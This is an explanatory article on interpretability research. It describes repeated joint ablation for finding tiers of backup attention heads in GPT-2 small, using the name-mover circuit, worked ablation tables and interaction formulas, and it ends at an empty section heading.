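# Repeated joint ablation and the search for successive tiers of backup attention heads

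## Attention heads, ablation and self-repair

Repeated joint ablation is a method for finding backup parts in a language model, which matter to a behaviour only once the parts that normally produce it are disabled. The method is motivated by a result in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", and three small units inside it, called attention heads, contribute most to that output. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues disabled all three at once in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

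Disabling the three heads did less damage than expected because other parts of the model made up for the loss. Those parts may have backups of their own. Checking for them requires some idea of what a head does and what "disabling" one involves.

### What a head reads and writes

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. GPT-2 small is a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. At every token position it maintains a vector of 768 numbers, which starts out encoding the token and its place in the text. Each layer takes this vector as input, computes something and adds the result back in. The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer receives the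 results of earlier layers through it. Since the layers' outputs add up, any component can influence any later one, even many layers on (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*).

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a block of neurons (an MLP). Researchers label the 144 heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. The MLP works on each position separately, and only attention moves information from one position to another, as Neel Nanda explains in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

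An attention head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, and the weights add up to one. It reads a small part of the residual stream at those positions, in proportion to the weights, then transforms what it has read and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate weight matrices determine where a head reads from and what it carries over.

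The model predicts the next word from the last position in the example sentence, the word "to". At that position, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which Wang and colleagues call name movers, attend mainly to "Mary" and add a vector that raises the score of the name they attend to. On average, they put 0.59 of their attention weight on the correct name. They attend more to "Mary" than to "John" because earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and write a signal that steers the name movers away from it.

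### Measuring the preference for "Mary"

After the last layer, a matrix (the unembedding) converts the final vector at "to" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The logit difference, or margin, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this kind, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a margin of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

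The margin doesn't change when something raises both names' scores equally, such as a general expectation that some name comes next. Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, partly because it also detects components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two prominent ones, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the margin.

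Because the residual stream is a sum, so is the margin. Write c₁, c₂ and so on for the vectors that the components have added at the last position, and d for the direction in which "Mary" gains on "John" (the unembedding vector of one name minus that of the other). Then, apart from a constant,

margin = d·c₁ + d·c₂ + d·c₃ + …

Each term is one component's direct contribution to the answer, excluding any effect it has on later components. LayerNorm, a normalisation step, rescales the whole stream just before the unembedding, so the sum holds only as long as that scale stays fixed.

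### Ways of removing a head

Ablating a head, or knocking it out, means replacing its output with something uninformative while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. Three replacements are standard in the literature.

- **Zero ablation** puts in a vector of zeros.
- **Mean ablation** puts in the head's average output over some set of texts.
- **Resample ablation** puts in the output that the head produced on some other text, and researchers usually average the effect over many such swaps.

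Setting a head's output to zero is not necessarily a neutral ablation, because later components may depend on the head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues suspected this and got noisy results from zeros, so they replaced outputs with their means instead. They averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so that the replacement preserved information about the sentence's grammar but removed the identity of the names and the fact that one of them repeats.

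*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from ablating a head. Deletion is the loss of the information the head carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm the replacement does by carrying wrong information, so that later components respond as if to a different sentence or to a combination of signals that never arose in training. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that least damaged the model's predictions. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median component, this constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 33% as much as means and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured by ordinary ablation of a typical component therefore comes from spoofing.

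That result is worrying for anyone ranking heads by small differences, though the answers to coarser questions still seem to hold. When Li and Subramani ablated whole groups of components in five models, they reached the same conclusions whether they replaced the components' outputs with means or with zeros.

### Why the two measures come apart

A head's ablation effect is the change in the margin after removing the head and recomputing everything that follows it. This can differ from the head's direct contribution. The heads that steer the name movers away from "John" write little towards the answer themselves, but removing them reduces the margin because the name movers then read from the wrong place. From cases like this, one would guess that an ablation effect is normally at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation removes the head's own output and may also disrupt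 anything that relied on it.

Self-repair has the opposite effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early head A and a later head B both write "Mary", and the rest of the model contributes a constant 0.7.

| Heads removed | A writes | B writes | Everything else | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| A | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| B | 2.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

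Head A contributes 2.0 directly to the margin, but removing it lowers the margin by only 0.7, because B's output grows from 0.3 to 1.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution, which here is −0.7 − (−2.0) = 1.3. If B were frozen at the 0.3 it writes in the unaltered model, removing A would lower the margin to 1.0.

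The table also shows that single removals can be badly misleading. Removing A alone causes a drop of 0.7 and removing B alone a drop of 0.3, for a total of 1.0, but removing both causes a drop of 2.3. Head B looks negligible in the intact model, but it supplies most of what remains once A is gone.

### Self-repair in real models

Wang and colleagues described the first case in 2022. When they knocked out the three name movers, other heads took over writing the name, and they labelled eight of these backup name movers. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that a later attention layer often contributes more after an earlier one is removed, and they gave the phenomenon that name. Rushing and Nanda then studied individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of hand-built sentences, and also found self-repair. It was incomplete and very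 noisy. The compensation for a single head could be close to nothing on one token and larger than the head's original contribution on another.

The terms "repair" and "backup" may imply too much about how models compensate for ablation. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that models repair themselves on purpose, but then traced part of the effect to LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream regardless of what the missing head did. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the compensating components respond in proportion to the missing signal, even in the unaltered model, rather than switching on after ablation. Here, a backup head is any head that contributes more to the behaviour when the primary heads (those that carry it in the unaltered model) are removed, whatever the mechanism.

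Ablating one component at a time understates importance, whatever the mechanism of self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the primary head scores low because something else compensates for its loss, and that the backup also scores low because it has little to do while the primary head is present.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat self-repair as a fairly minor problem. They compare a head and its backup to an OR gate, in which either input is enough, but note that the backup usually compensates only partially. If backups restore 70% of a head's contribution, ablation still reveals the other 30%, which is enough to detect an important head. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large underestimate seldom changes which ones appear important.

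It is reasonable to expect ablating a primary head to have a noticeable effect even after self-repair, although ablating the three name movers together caused only a 5% drop. The same expectation doesn't hold for backup heads, because they have no large effect in the intact model. Finding them requires ablating the primary heads first.

### The loop

Repeated joint ablation does this over and over, in four steps.

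1. **Remove.** Ablate all the known primary heads in the same run of the model. This is a joint ablation.
2. **Remeasure.** With those heads still out, ablate each remaining head in turn and record how much further the margin falls. This further fall is the head's conditional effect.
3. **Add.** Put the heads that have newly become important into the removed set.
4. **Repeat.** Go back to the first step with the larger set.

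One cycle is a round, and the backup heads that a round exposes for the first time form a tier. In the invented example, removing A in the first round raises B's effect from 0.3 to 1.6, so B belongs to the first tier. Gong and colleagues rank heads by the growth in their effect because a head whose effect was 1.6 both before and after A's removal would be important but not a backup for A.

If the table's entry for "everything else" with both A and B ablated were 1.5 instead of 0.7, something in that group would be compensating for the loss of B, and we would run a second round to look for it. The first question is how many times this can happen in a real model, and therefore how many tiers there are, since the definition of a backup does not limit the number to one.

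GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and 487,344 possible triples, and larger sets soon become too numerous to test exhaustively. The loop instead grows a single set of heads to remove, which takes roughly one measurement per remaining head in each round. Because the loop follows only one path, it can miss two backups that cover for each other if removing either one alone changes very little.

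Small conditional effects are an obvious sign to stop the search, but a large effect in a late round is hard to interpret. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a model into internal states that no input would produce, where its behaviour becomes erratic. Each round removes more heads, which may increase this risk. A head that first becomes important in the fifth round might be a later-tier backup for the task, or its effect might be an artefact of the earlier ablations.

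## The knockout that revealed backup name movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues were not looking for backups. They wanted to explain how GPT-2 small comes to prefer "Mary" to "John", and they came across the backup heads while checking that they had found every head that writes the answer. Their explanation takes the form of a circuit, a subset of the model's components that together carry out the task. It contains 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes. (The abstract on the conference's website gives 28, but the heads listed in the paper add up to 26.)

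### The circuit

The table lists the classes roughly in the order that information passes through them. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the second clause, "John" in the example.

| Class | Heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", attend back to "John" |
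| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varied |

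The first three classes detect that "John" occurs twice and where it occurred first. The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the last position as two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the place in the sentence to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by inserting S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences. The average margin fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when they reversed only the name signal. It fell to −0.99 when they reversed only the place signal and to −3.16 when they reversed both, so in these two cases the model scored "John" higher on average.

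The name movers copy whichever name the S-inhibition heads don't steer them away from. Any other head that reads the same signals and copies names at the last position could in principle do the same.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) provides independent evidence that the three heads copy names. Its method, which classifies heads from their weights alone, labels all three name movers as copying names and both negative name movers as suppressing them.

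### Path patching

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, starting with the heads that contribute directly to the answer. Ordinary ablation can't identify these heads, so they used path patching, which tests one route through the model at a time. For the direct route from a head to the logits, it works as follows.

1. Run the model on a Mary-and-John sentence and store the output of every head. Do the same for a second sentence in which three unrelated names appear and none repeats.
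2. Run the first sentence again. Give the head under test its output from the second sentence, and freeze every other head at its stored output from the first. The MLPs and LayerNorm recompute as usual.
3. Convert the final residual stream into logits and compare the margin with the original one.

The researchers averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Because the other heads are frozen, self-repair by attention heads can't hide the effect of the swap. The MLPs can still react, so path patching measures something slightly broader than the direct contribution defined earlier.

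The same technique works for routes that end in the middle of the model. In step 2, the researchers record the input the receiving head would have gotten, then run the first sentence normally, replacing only that input. Path patching to the logits first identified the name movers and the negative name movers. Patching to the part of the name movers that determines where they attend then identified the S-inhibition heads, and patching to what those heads carry over identified the duplicate token and induction heads. The researchers found the previous token heads last.

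### The knockout

Every class in the circuit had more than one head doing much the same work, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed others like them. To check, they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their means at once. If these had been the only heads able to supply "Mary", most of the margin should have disappeared, but it fell only 5%, to roughly 3.4.

They then ran path patching to the logits again, with the three name movers still knocked out. Heads that had slightly supported "Mary" in the intact model were now the main contributors. Of the two negative name movers, head 11.10 pushed against the answer less than before, and head 10.7 now pushed towards it.

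This was one round of the loop, except that Wang and colleagues ranked the remaining heads by path patching instead of by conditional effect. The two rankings can differ because a head that supports the answer only by influencing a backup head would score close to zero on path patching but could score high on conditional effect.

A sceptic might suspect the replacement. Average outputs can retain useful information, and if the means still favoured the right name a little, a 5% drop would say less about backups than it seems to. Gong and colleagues repeated the knockout in 2026 with zeros, which carry no information about the sentence, and the margin fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. The drop is larger but still small. (Their starting margin is lower than 3.56, perhaps because their test sentences follow one template and Wang and colleagues used fifteen.)

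### Which heads count as backups

After the knockout, the heads that directly supported the answer also included S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues excluded heads that already belonged to another class and kept the eight others whose effect on the margin exceeded 2%. They describe this choice as arbitrary and say the exact selection makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

The eight backup name movers don't have much in common. Wang and colleagues looked at where each one attends and what it writes when the model is intact.

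- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble name movers. They attend to "Mary" and write it.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and to the first "John", and write both names.
- Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly writes "John".
- Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". The paper's appendix has it writing against that name, while the main text has it copying the name.

The appendix's account of head 9.7 fits better with the head's place on the list, because writing against "John" would raise the margin. Head 11.2 is harder to understand, since a head that mainly writes "John" should lower the margin. It may behave differently once the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues say they did not investigate this variety thoroughly.

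The four heads that resemble name movers are the clearest cases. Gong and colleagues measured head 10.6 before and after the knockout. In the intact model, it already puts 0.29 of its attention on the correct name but adds only 0.07 to the margin. After the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21.

Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, could not have reacted to the knockout. All heads in a layer read the same input, so a head can respond only to a change in an earlier layer. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so these two layer 9 heads write the same vectors whether or not the name movers are working. Their measured effect on the answer can still change, because later MLPs and the final LayerNorm may process those vectors differently after the knockout, but they don't change their own output to compensate as 10.6 does. They could still qualify as backups because the 2% threshold applied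 to the size of a head's effect after the knockout, so a head could pass even if its effect had not grown.

The filters also excluded heads such as 10.7, which went from opposing the answer to supporting it. It would count as a backup under the definition used here, but Wang and colleagues had already classed it as a negative name mover. Gong and colleagues later looked for dormant name movers without removing anything. They picked heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. They found five, three of which were on the list of eight. The other two were 11.1 and 11.6. The direct contribution of these five as a group rose more after the knockout than that of comparable heads.

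The boundary of the first tier in GPT-2 small thus depends on the analysts' choices. With a threshold of 1% or 4%, or a different rule about heads they had already classified, the same experiment would have given a different number of backups.

### Removing the heads one after another

Backups make it difficult to tell whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that had no backups or negative name movers. They ran each circuit on its own, replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's mean. The simpler circuit matched the intact model more closely, coming within 0.1 of its margin of 3.56, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. But when the researchers knocked out a whole class of heads from both the simpler circuit and the model, the model kept far more of its margin.

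For this reason they required a complete circuit to respond as the model does to the removal of any subset of its heads. (Their 26-head circuit met this test for random subsets and whole classes, though a greedy search found sets for which it failed badly.)

They also wanted to show that each of the 26 heads was needed. Removing a backup on its own would make it look useless, so they looked for a setting in which it mattered: some set K of other heads such that, with K already gone, removing the head as well changes the margin. As a formula, with F for the average margin and C for the circuit, the score for a head v is

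|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|.

For the three name movers and six of the backups, K consisted of the heads already tested, so the margin after each removal is the starting point for the next.

| Head removed | Class | Margin afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.62 | – |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.26 | −0.36 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 1.91 | −0.35 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 2.11 | +0.20 |
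| 10.10 | Backup | 1.88 | −0.23 |
| 10.6 | Backup | 1.65 | −0.23 |
| 10.2 | Backup | 1.49 | −0.16 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 1.37 | −0.12 |
| 11.2 | Backup | 0.95 | −0.42 |
| 9.7 | Backup | 0.81 | −0.14 |

All of this takes place inside the isolated circuit. The 118 heads outside it are held at their mean values throughout, so they can't respond to the knockout, and only heads still inside the circuit can take over.

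That may be why removing 9.6 raised the margin. It was the only name mover left by then, and without it the remaining backups could write more and the negative name movers had less to counteract. Together these effects could outweigh the loss of 9.6, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their score ignores the sign of a change, so the rise of 0.20 counted as evidence that 9.6 was needed.

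Removing the three name movers reduced the isolated circuit's margin by 0.51, about a fifth, but reduced the whole model's by only about 0.18. The difference of 0.33 is compensation that the whole model can supply but the circuit's 26 heads alone cannot. Gong and colleagues measured this gap with their own sentences and got 0.30. They got 0.47 for a circuit without the eight backups, so adding the eight closes a little over a third of the gap.

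After the name movers were removed, ablating six backup heads cut the margin from 2.11 to 0.81, so these heads were carrying well over half of what remained. The individual drops are less informative because each depends on which heads had already been removed. Ablating head 11.2 caused the largest drop, 0.42, although in the intact model it mainly writes "John". It was removed second to last, so the table doesn't show how much the margin would have fallen if it had been removed at the start.

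The other two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, are not in the chain. Wang and colleagues tested them against a different set, which they describe only as all name movers and negative heads, and removing either one reduced the margin from 0.45 to 0.41. So 9.0 has one of the two smallest effects of any backup, even though it is one of the four heads that most resemble a name mover.

The paper's first version, the source of these figures, also contains a discrepancy. A circuit that misses the model's 3.56 by 0.46 should have a margin of 3.10, but the sequence starts at 2.62. Other entries fit the lower figure better. Removing 11.10 alone gave a margin of 3.13, removing 10.7 alone gave 3.27, and removing both gave 4.07. With a start of 2.62, removing either negative head raised the margin by at least 0.5. If the start were 3.10, removing 11.10 would have added only 0.03, which would be odd for one of the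 two heads that most strongly oppose the answer. The differences between steps are probably more reliable than the comparison with the circuit's headline score.

The sequence resembles repeated joint ablation but doesn't include a search for new backups. The researchers worked through an existing list of heads and did not remeasure all the others after each removal to see whether any had become important, so they could not have found a backup that was missing from the list.

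### How much of the compensation the eight account for

Gong and colleagues also added up the heads' direct contributions towards "Mary" before and after the knockout. Subtracting these from the margin gives the contribution of everything else, mainly the MLPs. Some entries are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Source of direct contribution | Intact model | Name movers zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
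| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 named backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The three name movers had supplied nearly the whole margin. After the knockout, other heads replaced about 90% of that contribution. The eight named backups supplied just under half of the replacement, and the remaining 133 heads supplied slightly more. The combined contribution of those 133 heads to the margin had been negative before the knockout and became positive after it.

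LayerNorm can't have caused that reversal, because scaling everything up by the same factor would have made a total of −0.77 more negative. Some of the 133 heads must have changed what they write, and they must be in layers 10 and 11, because only those heads come after any of the name movers. Besides 10.0 and the six named backups, those layers contain 17 heads, including both negative name movers.

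The negative name movers very likely supply a good part of the 1.17. Wang and colleagues saw both change in the direction that would add to it. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how much their direct contribution grew, head 10.7 repeatedly came in the top eight, ahead of at least one named backup. The totals don't separate the contribution of these two heads from that of the other 15.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) gives a reason why negative heads and backup heads react at the same time. Its evidence is how strongly, according to the weights, a name mover's output affects where heads in layers 10 and 11 attend. When the name movers write "Mary", negative heads attend to "Mary" more and backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the negative heads subtract less and the backup heads add more. This explains why a negative head subtracts less, but not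 why 10.7 ends up supporting the answer.

The word "backup" fits heads such as 10.6 better than it fits the negative heads. After the knockout, 10.6 copies the name more strongly, as a name mover would. A negative head doesn't supply the name, but it preserves the margin just as well by suppressing the name less. A search that ranks heads by the growth of their direct contribution will find both kinds and can't distinguish them.

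### Dropout as an explanation

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that backups exist because of dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each step so that the model cannot rely too heavily on any of them. A model trained this way might learn to work around parts that fail. They left the origin of the effect open.

The idea has a gap, because standard dropout removes scattered individual values, while a knockout removes entire heads. Training with dropout may or may not protect a model against knockouts.

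It also implies that models trained without dropout should compensate much less. *Circuits in the wild*, an index of open problems by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, lists this as a question and suggests testing it on GPT-Neo, an open model whose developers did not use dropout. One version is the same size as GPT-2 small. The comparison may not be clean, though, because according to the index GPT-Neo seems to do the Mary-and-John task by passing information through its MLPs, so it might have no close equivalent of the three name movers to knock out.

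Later work bears on the prediction only indirectly. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but this is evidence against the dropout explanation only for families trained without dropout. Gong and colleagues included a larger GPT-Neo when they tested how models continue repeated random sequences. They took circuits for that behaviour and added the heads whose importance grew most when known heads were removed. In all eight models from outside the GPT-2 family, these heads completed the circuit better than randomly chosen ones did. This is some evidence that heads in a model trained without dropout also become more important when others fail, but it is very different from repeating the name-mover knockout in such a model.

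A stronger reason for doubt is that much of the compensation can be explained without learned robustness. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of the self-repair they measured to LayerNorm, which would rescale the residual stream however the model had been trained. Negative name movers react because they have less to suppress. Dropout is most plausible as an explanation for heads like 10.6 and 10.10, which it might still have encouraged to develop.

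Wang and colleagues mention another possibility in a footnote. They think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but parts with different jobs can look redundant on a narrow set of sentences. Two heads might both copy "Mary" here and do different things in most other text. Their results give this some support. On strings of random tokens repeated once, most of the name movers and backups also write towards the correct next token, so these heads evidently do more than copy names.

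## Why some backups appear only after others are removed

Wang and colleagues stopped after one round of ablation. The results of a second round would have depended on choices that are left implicit in a single knockout. For example, the way a head's importance is measured can determine whether a later tier appears.

### The loop as an algorithm

Let m(S) be the average margin when the heads in a set S are ablated together, so m(∅) is the intact model's average margin. The loop tracks S, the heads removed so far, and U, the candidates still in place.

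1. Put the known primary heads in S and all other heads in U.
2. Ablate S and compute a score for every head u in U.
3. Apply a selection rule to the scores to get a set A of heads to add.
4. If A is empty, stop. Otherwise, move A from U to S and go back to step 2.

The score could be a head's direct contribution while S is out of action. One run of the model gives this for every head at once, but only if the researcher knows which answers to compare. The alternative is the conditional effect, which in this notation is

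e(u | S) = m(S) − m(S ∪ {u})

This takes a separate run for each head, and it includes whatever u does through later components.

A researcher can use either score as it stands or subtract its value in the intact model. For conditional effects, the difference e(u | S) − e(u | ∅) is how much u's effect has grown since the start. From the second round on, the researcher can instead subtract the previous round's value to isolate what the latest removal exposed. A head that just missed the threshold in one round may pass it in the next after hardly changing, and only the comparison with the previous round would show this.

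The selection rule might take the single best head, the best eight, or every head above a threshold, as Wang and colleagues' 2% rule did. Adding one head at a time to the ablated set takes more rounds, but adding many at once can merge two tiers into one.

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, is a single pass through step 2 in which the researcher supplies S. They note that the researcher can then enlarge S and repeat the scan, reusing the intact measurements, which roughly halves the work of each later round.

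### The growth score

Gong and colleagues measure changes in the model's whole output instead of the margin. Ablating a head shifts the logits of all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary. They take the variance of those shifts, weighting each token by the probability that the intact model gave it, so very unlikely tokens count for little. They then average over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the model's probabilities nor this variance.

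Call this quantity the energy of an ablation. The growth score of a head is then

energy of ablating u with S already removed − energy of ablating u in the intact model.

Scoring doesn't require anyone to specify the right answer. With three primary heads and 141 candidates, it takes 283 evaluations of the prompts, plus one for the intact model.

Because energy is a squared quantity, equal increases in effect don't produce equal scores. A head whose effect rises from 1.0 to 1.1 scores 0.21, while one whose effect rises from 0 to 0.3 scores only 0.09. The score can therefore rank a head that was already active above a backup that was dormant. Dividing the two energies instead of subtracting them would correct for this. Gong and colleagues also test this ratio but keep subtraction as the default, partly because the ratio becomes unstable when the intact effect is close to zero.

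Squaring also discards direction, so energy scores a head that does more and more harm as highly as one that does more and more good. A conditional effect on the margin keeps its sign, which can matter in GPT-2 small. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) removed the 118 heads outside the Mary-and-John circuit. This lowered the margin by 1.44 with the circuit in place but raised it by 1.08 with the circuit's 26 heads already removed, so the same heads helped in the first case and hurt in the second.

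### A backup that looks irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to recognise from certain measurements of the intact model. Their proof constructs an example with a primary path, a backup b and an irrelevant unit n. Let q be 1 when the primary is present and 0 when it is removed. Both b and n have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. The output is

q + (1 − q) × b,

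and n doesn't enter the formula. While the primary is present, 1 − q is zero, so the output ignores b.

| Measurement | b | n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of the output to that activation | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating the unit alone | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating it after the primary | 1 | 0 |

Any score computed from the first three rows must rate b and n the same. Only the fourth row, the conditional effect, separates them.

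In this construction, b's activation stays at 1 throughout. Removing the primary changes only whether the later computation uses b. The same may be true of heads 9.0 and 9.7 in GPT-2 small, which come too early in the model for the name movers' output to affect them.

Removing the primary alone does not reduce performance here, because b replaces it completely. Single ablations would therefore miss the primary too, and a loop that relied on them would leave S empty. Gong and colleagues treat finding the primary set as a separate problem.

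The theorem covers three kinds of measurement, each taken on one unit at a time. It leaves open whether attention patterns, weights or correlations between heads could reveal a backup in the intact model. The first two did so in Gong and colleagues' search for dormant name movers. Real backups, including head 10.6, are also seldom completely dormant. So the proof shows that the simplest scores taken from the intact model aren't guaranteed to find backups, but how badly they do in practice has to be measured.

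### Interactions between heads

Let L(M) be the loss from removing a set M, that is, m(∅) − m(M). If two heads A and B had nothing to do with each other, removing both would cost L(A) + L(B). Their interaction is the amount by which the real loss differs:

I(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B)

In the earlier invented example of heads A and B, this is 2.3 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.3. Removing either head increases the other's effect by the same amount. Because growth in the margin effect is symmetrical, it doesn't show which of the two heads is the backup. The researcher makes that distinction by putting A in S, usually because A writes most of the answer in the intact model.

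Two heads interact positively when each matters more without the other, as with a primary head and its backup, and negatively when each matters less. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions in all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the earlier heads that detect the repeated name. The S-inhibition heads use the signal from the earlier heads, so removing one head in a pair reduces the effect of removing the other.

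Their results for the backup name movers are more mixed. Removing the name movers raised the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of head 11.2 from −0.36 to 0.24. The effects of heads 10.6 and 11.9 rose by about 0.1 or less. But the effects of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, changed by no more than 0.02. This is expected for head 9.0, which cannot respond to the knockout, but heads 10.1 and 10.10 can respond. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of backup, though a flat conditional effect can also arise when other backups compensate for the head being tested.

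The interaction is easy to find for whole groups of heads. Gong and colleagues report that removing the three name movers reduced the margin by 0.28, removing the eight backups reduced it by 0.30, and removing all eleven reduced it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is 0.72, which is larger than the two separate reductions combined. The effects of removing random sets of the same size were roughly additive.

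Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a larger gap in small transformers trained to sort numbers. Removing apparently dispensable attention heads one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times more than the individual results predict, but compares it with the average single loss and should use the sum of the single losses. Ye's counts imply about 3.5 such heads per model, so the sum would be about 11 points and the ratio about four.

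Measuring by accuracy may inflate even that figure. Ye counted a sequence as correct only if every number was right, so the model's preference for the right answer can shrink considerably before accuracy falls. The size of an interaction depends on the measurement scale as well as on the model.

### Three heads, two of them backups

With more than two heads, some of the loss may not be attributable to any pair. For example, a primary head p writes 1 towards the answer, a backup b writes 0.6 of whatever is missing, and a later backup c writes 0.6 of whatever is still missing after b.

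| Heads removed | p writes | b writes | c writes | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b, c or both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| p | 0 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| p and b | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| p and c | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| p, b and c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three-way interaction is what remains of the full loss after accounting for all single heads and pairs:

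I(p, b, c) = L(p, b, c) − L(p, b) − L(p, c) − L(b, c) + L(p) + L(b) + L(c)

The single losses are added back because each pair's loss already contains them. Substituting the values from the table gives 1 − 0.40 − 0.40 − 0 + 0.16 + 0 + 0 = 0.36. Of the other terms, I(p) is 0.16, I(p, b) and I(p, c) are both 0.24, and the rest are zero. All the terms add up to the full loss of 1.

Gong and colleagues prove that, in general, the conditional effect of u given S is the sum of every interaction that contains u and otherwise only heads from S. Subtracting u's own intact effect leaves all the interactions that link u to S, however many heads they involve. One measurement captures this whole sum. Calculating only the pairwise part for the three name movers would take 567 evaluations instead of 283 and would still omit interactions among three or more heads.

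The rule also has a limit. The sum is complete for the heads in S, but it contains no interaction that involves a backup still in place. In the example, with only p removed,

e(c | p) = I(c) + I(p, c) = 0 + 0.24 = 0.24.

The 0.36 that all three heads share is absent, because b is still working. Removing b adds it:

e(c | p, b) = I(c) + I(p, c) + I(b, c) + I(p, b, c) = 0 + 0.24 + 0 + 0.36 = 0.60.

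This is why another round of ablation can reveal something that the previous round could not, even if its measurements were exact. The increase from 0.24 to 0.60 between the two rounds consists entirely of interactions involving b.

Removing p, b and c in turn causes losses of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.60. Losses can therefore rise during a search simply because fewer backups remain, so a large effect in a late round is not necessarily an artefact of heavy ablation.

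Individual backups are harder to detect in longer chains. Suppose n backups act in sequence, each restoring a fraction r of what is still missing. Once p is ablated along with k of the backups, ablating one more has an effect of r(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹. For eight backups that each restore 60%, the effect in the first round is about 0.001 per head. Each removal then multiplies the effect of the next by 2.5, until the last remaining backup has an effect of 0.60.

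GPT-2 small's eight backups don't behave like such a chain. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, ablating one backup reduced the margin by 0.102 on average, or about 0.82 summed over all eight. Removing all eight at once reduced it by 1.02 (the loss of 1.30 for all eleven heads minus 0.28 for the name movers). The backups do compensate for one another, but separate ablations miss only about a fifth of their joint effect. This comparison covers only the eight known heads, so it can't rule out a well-hidden tier elsewhere in the model.

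### Perfect repair

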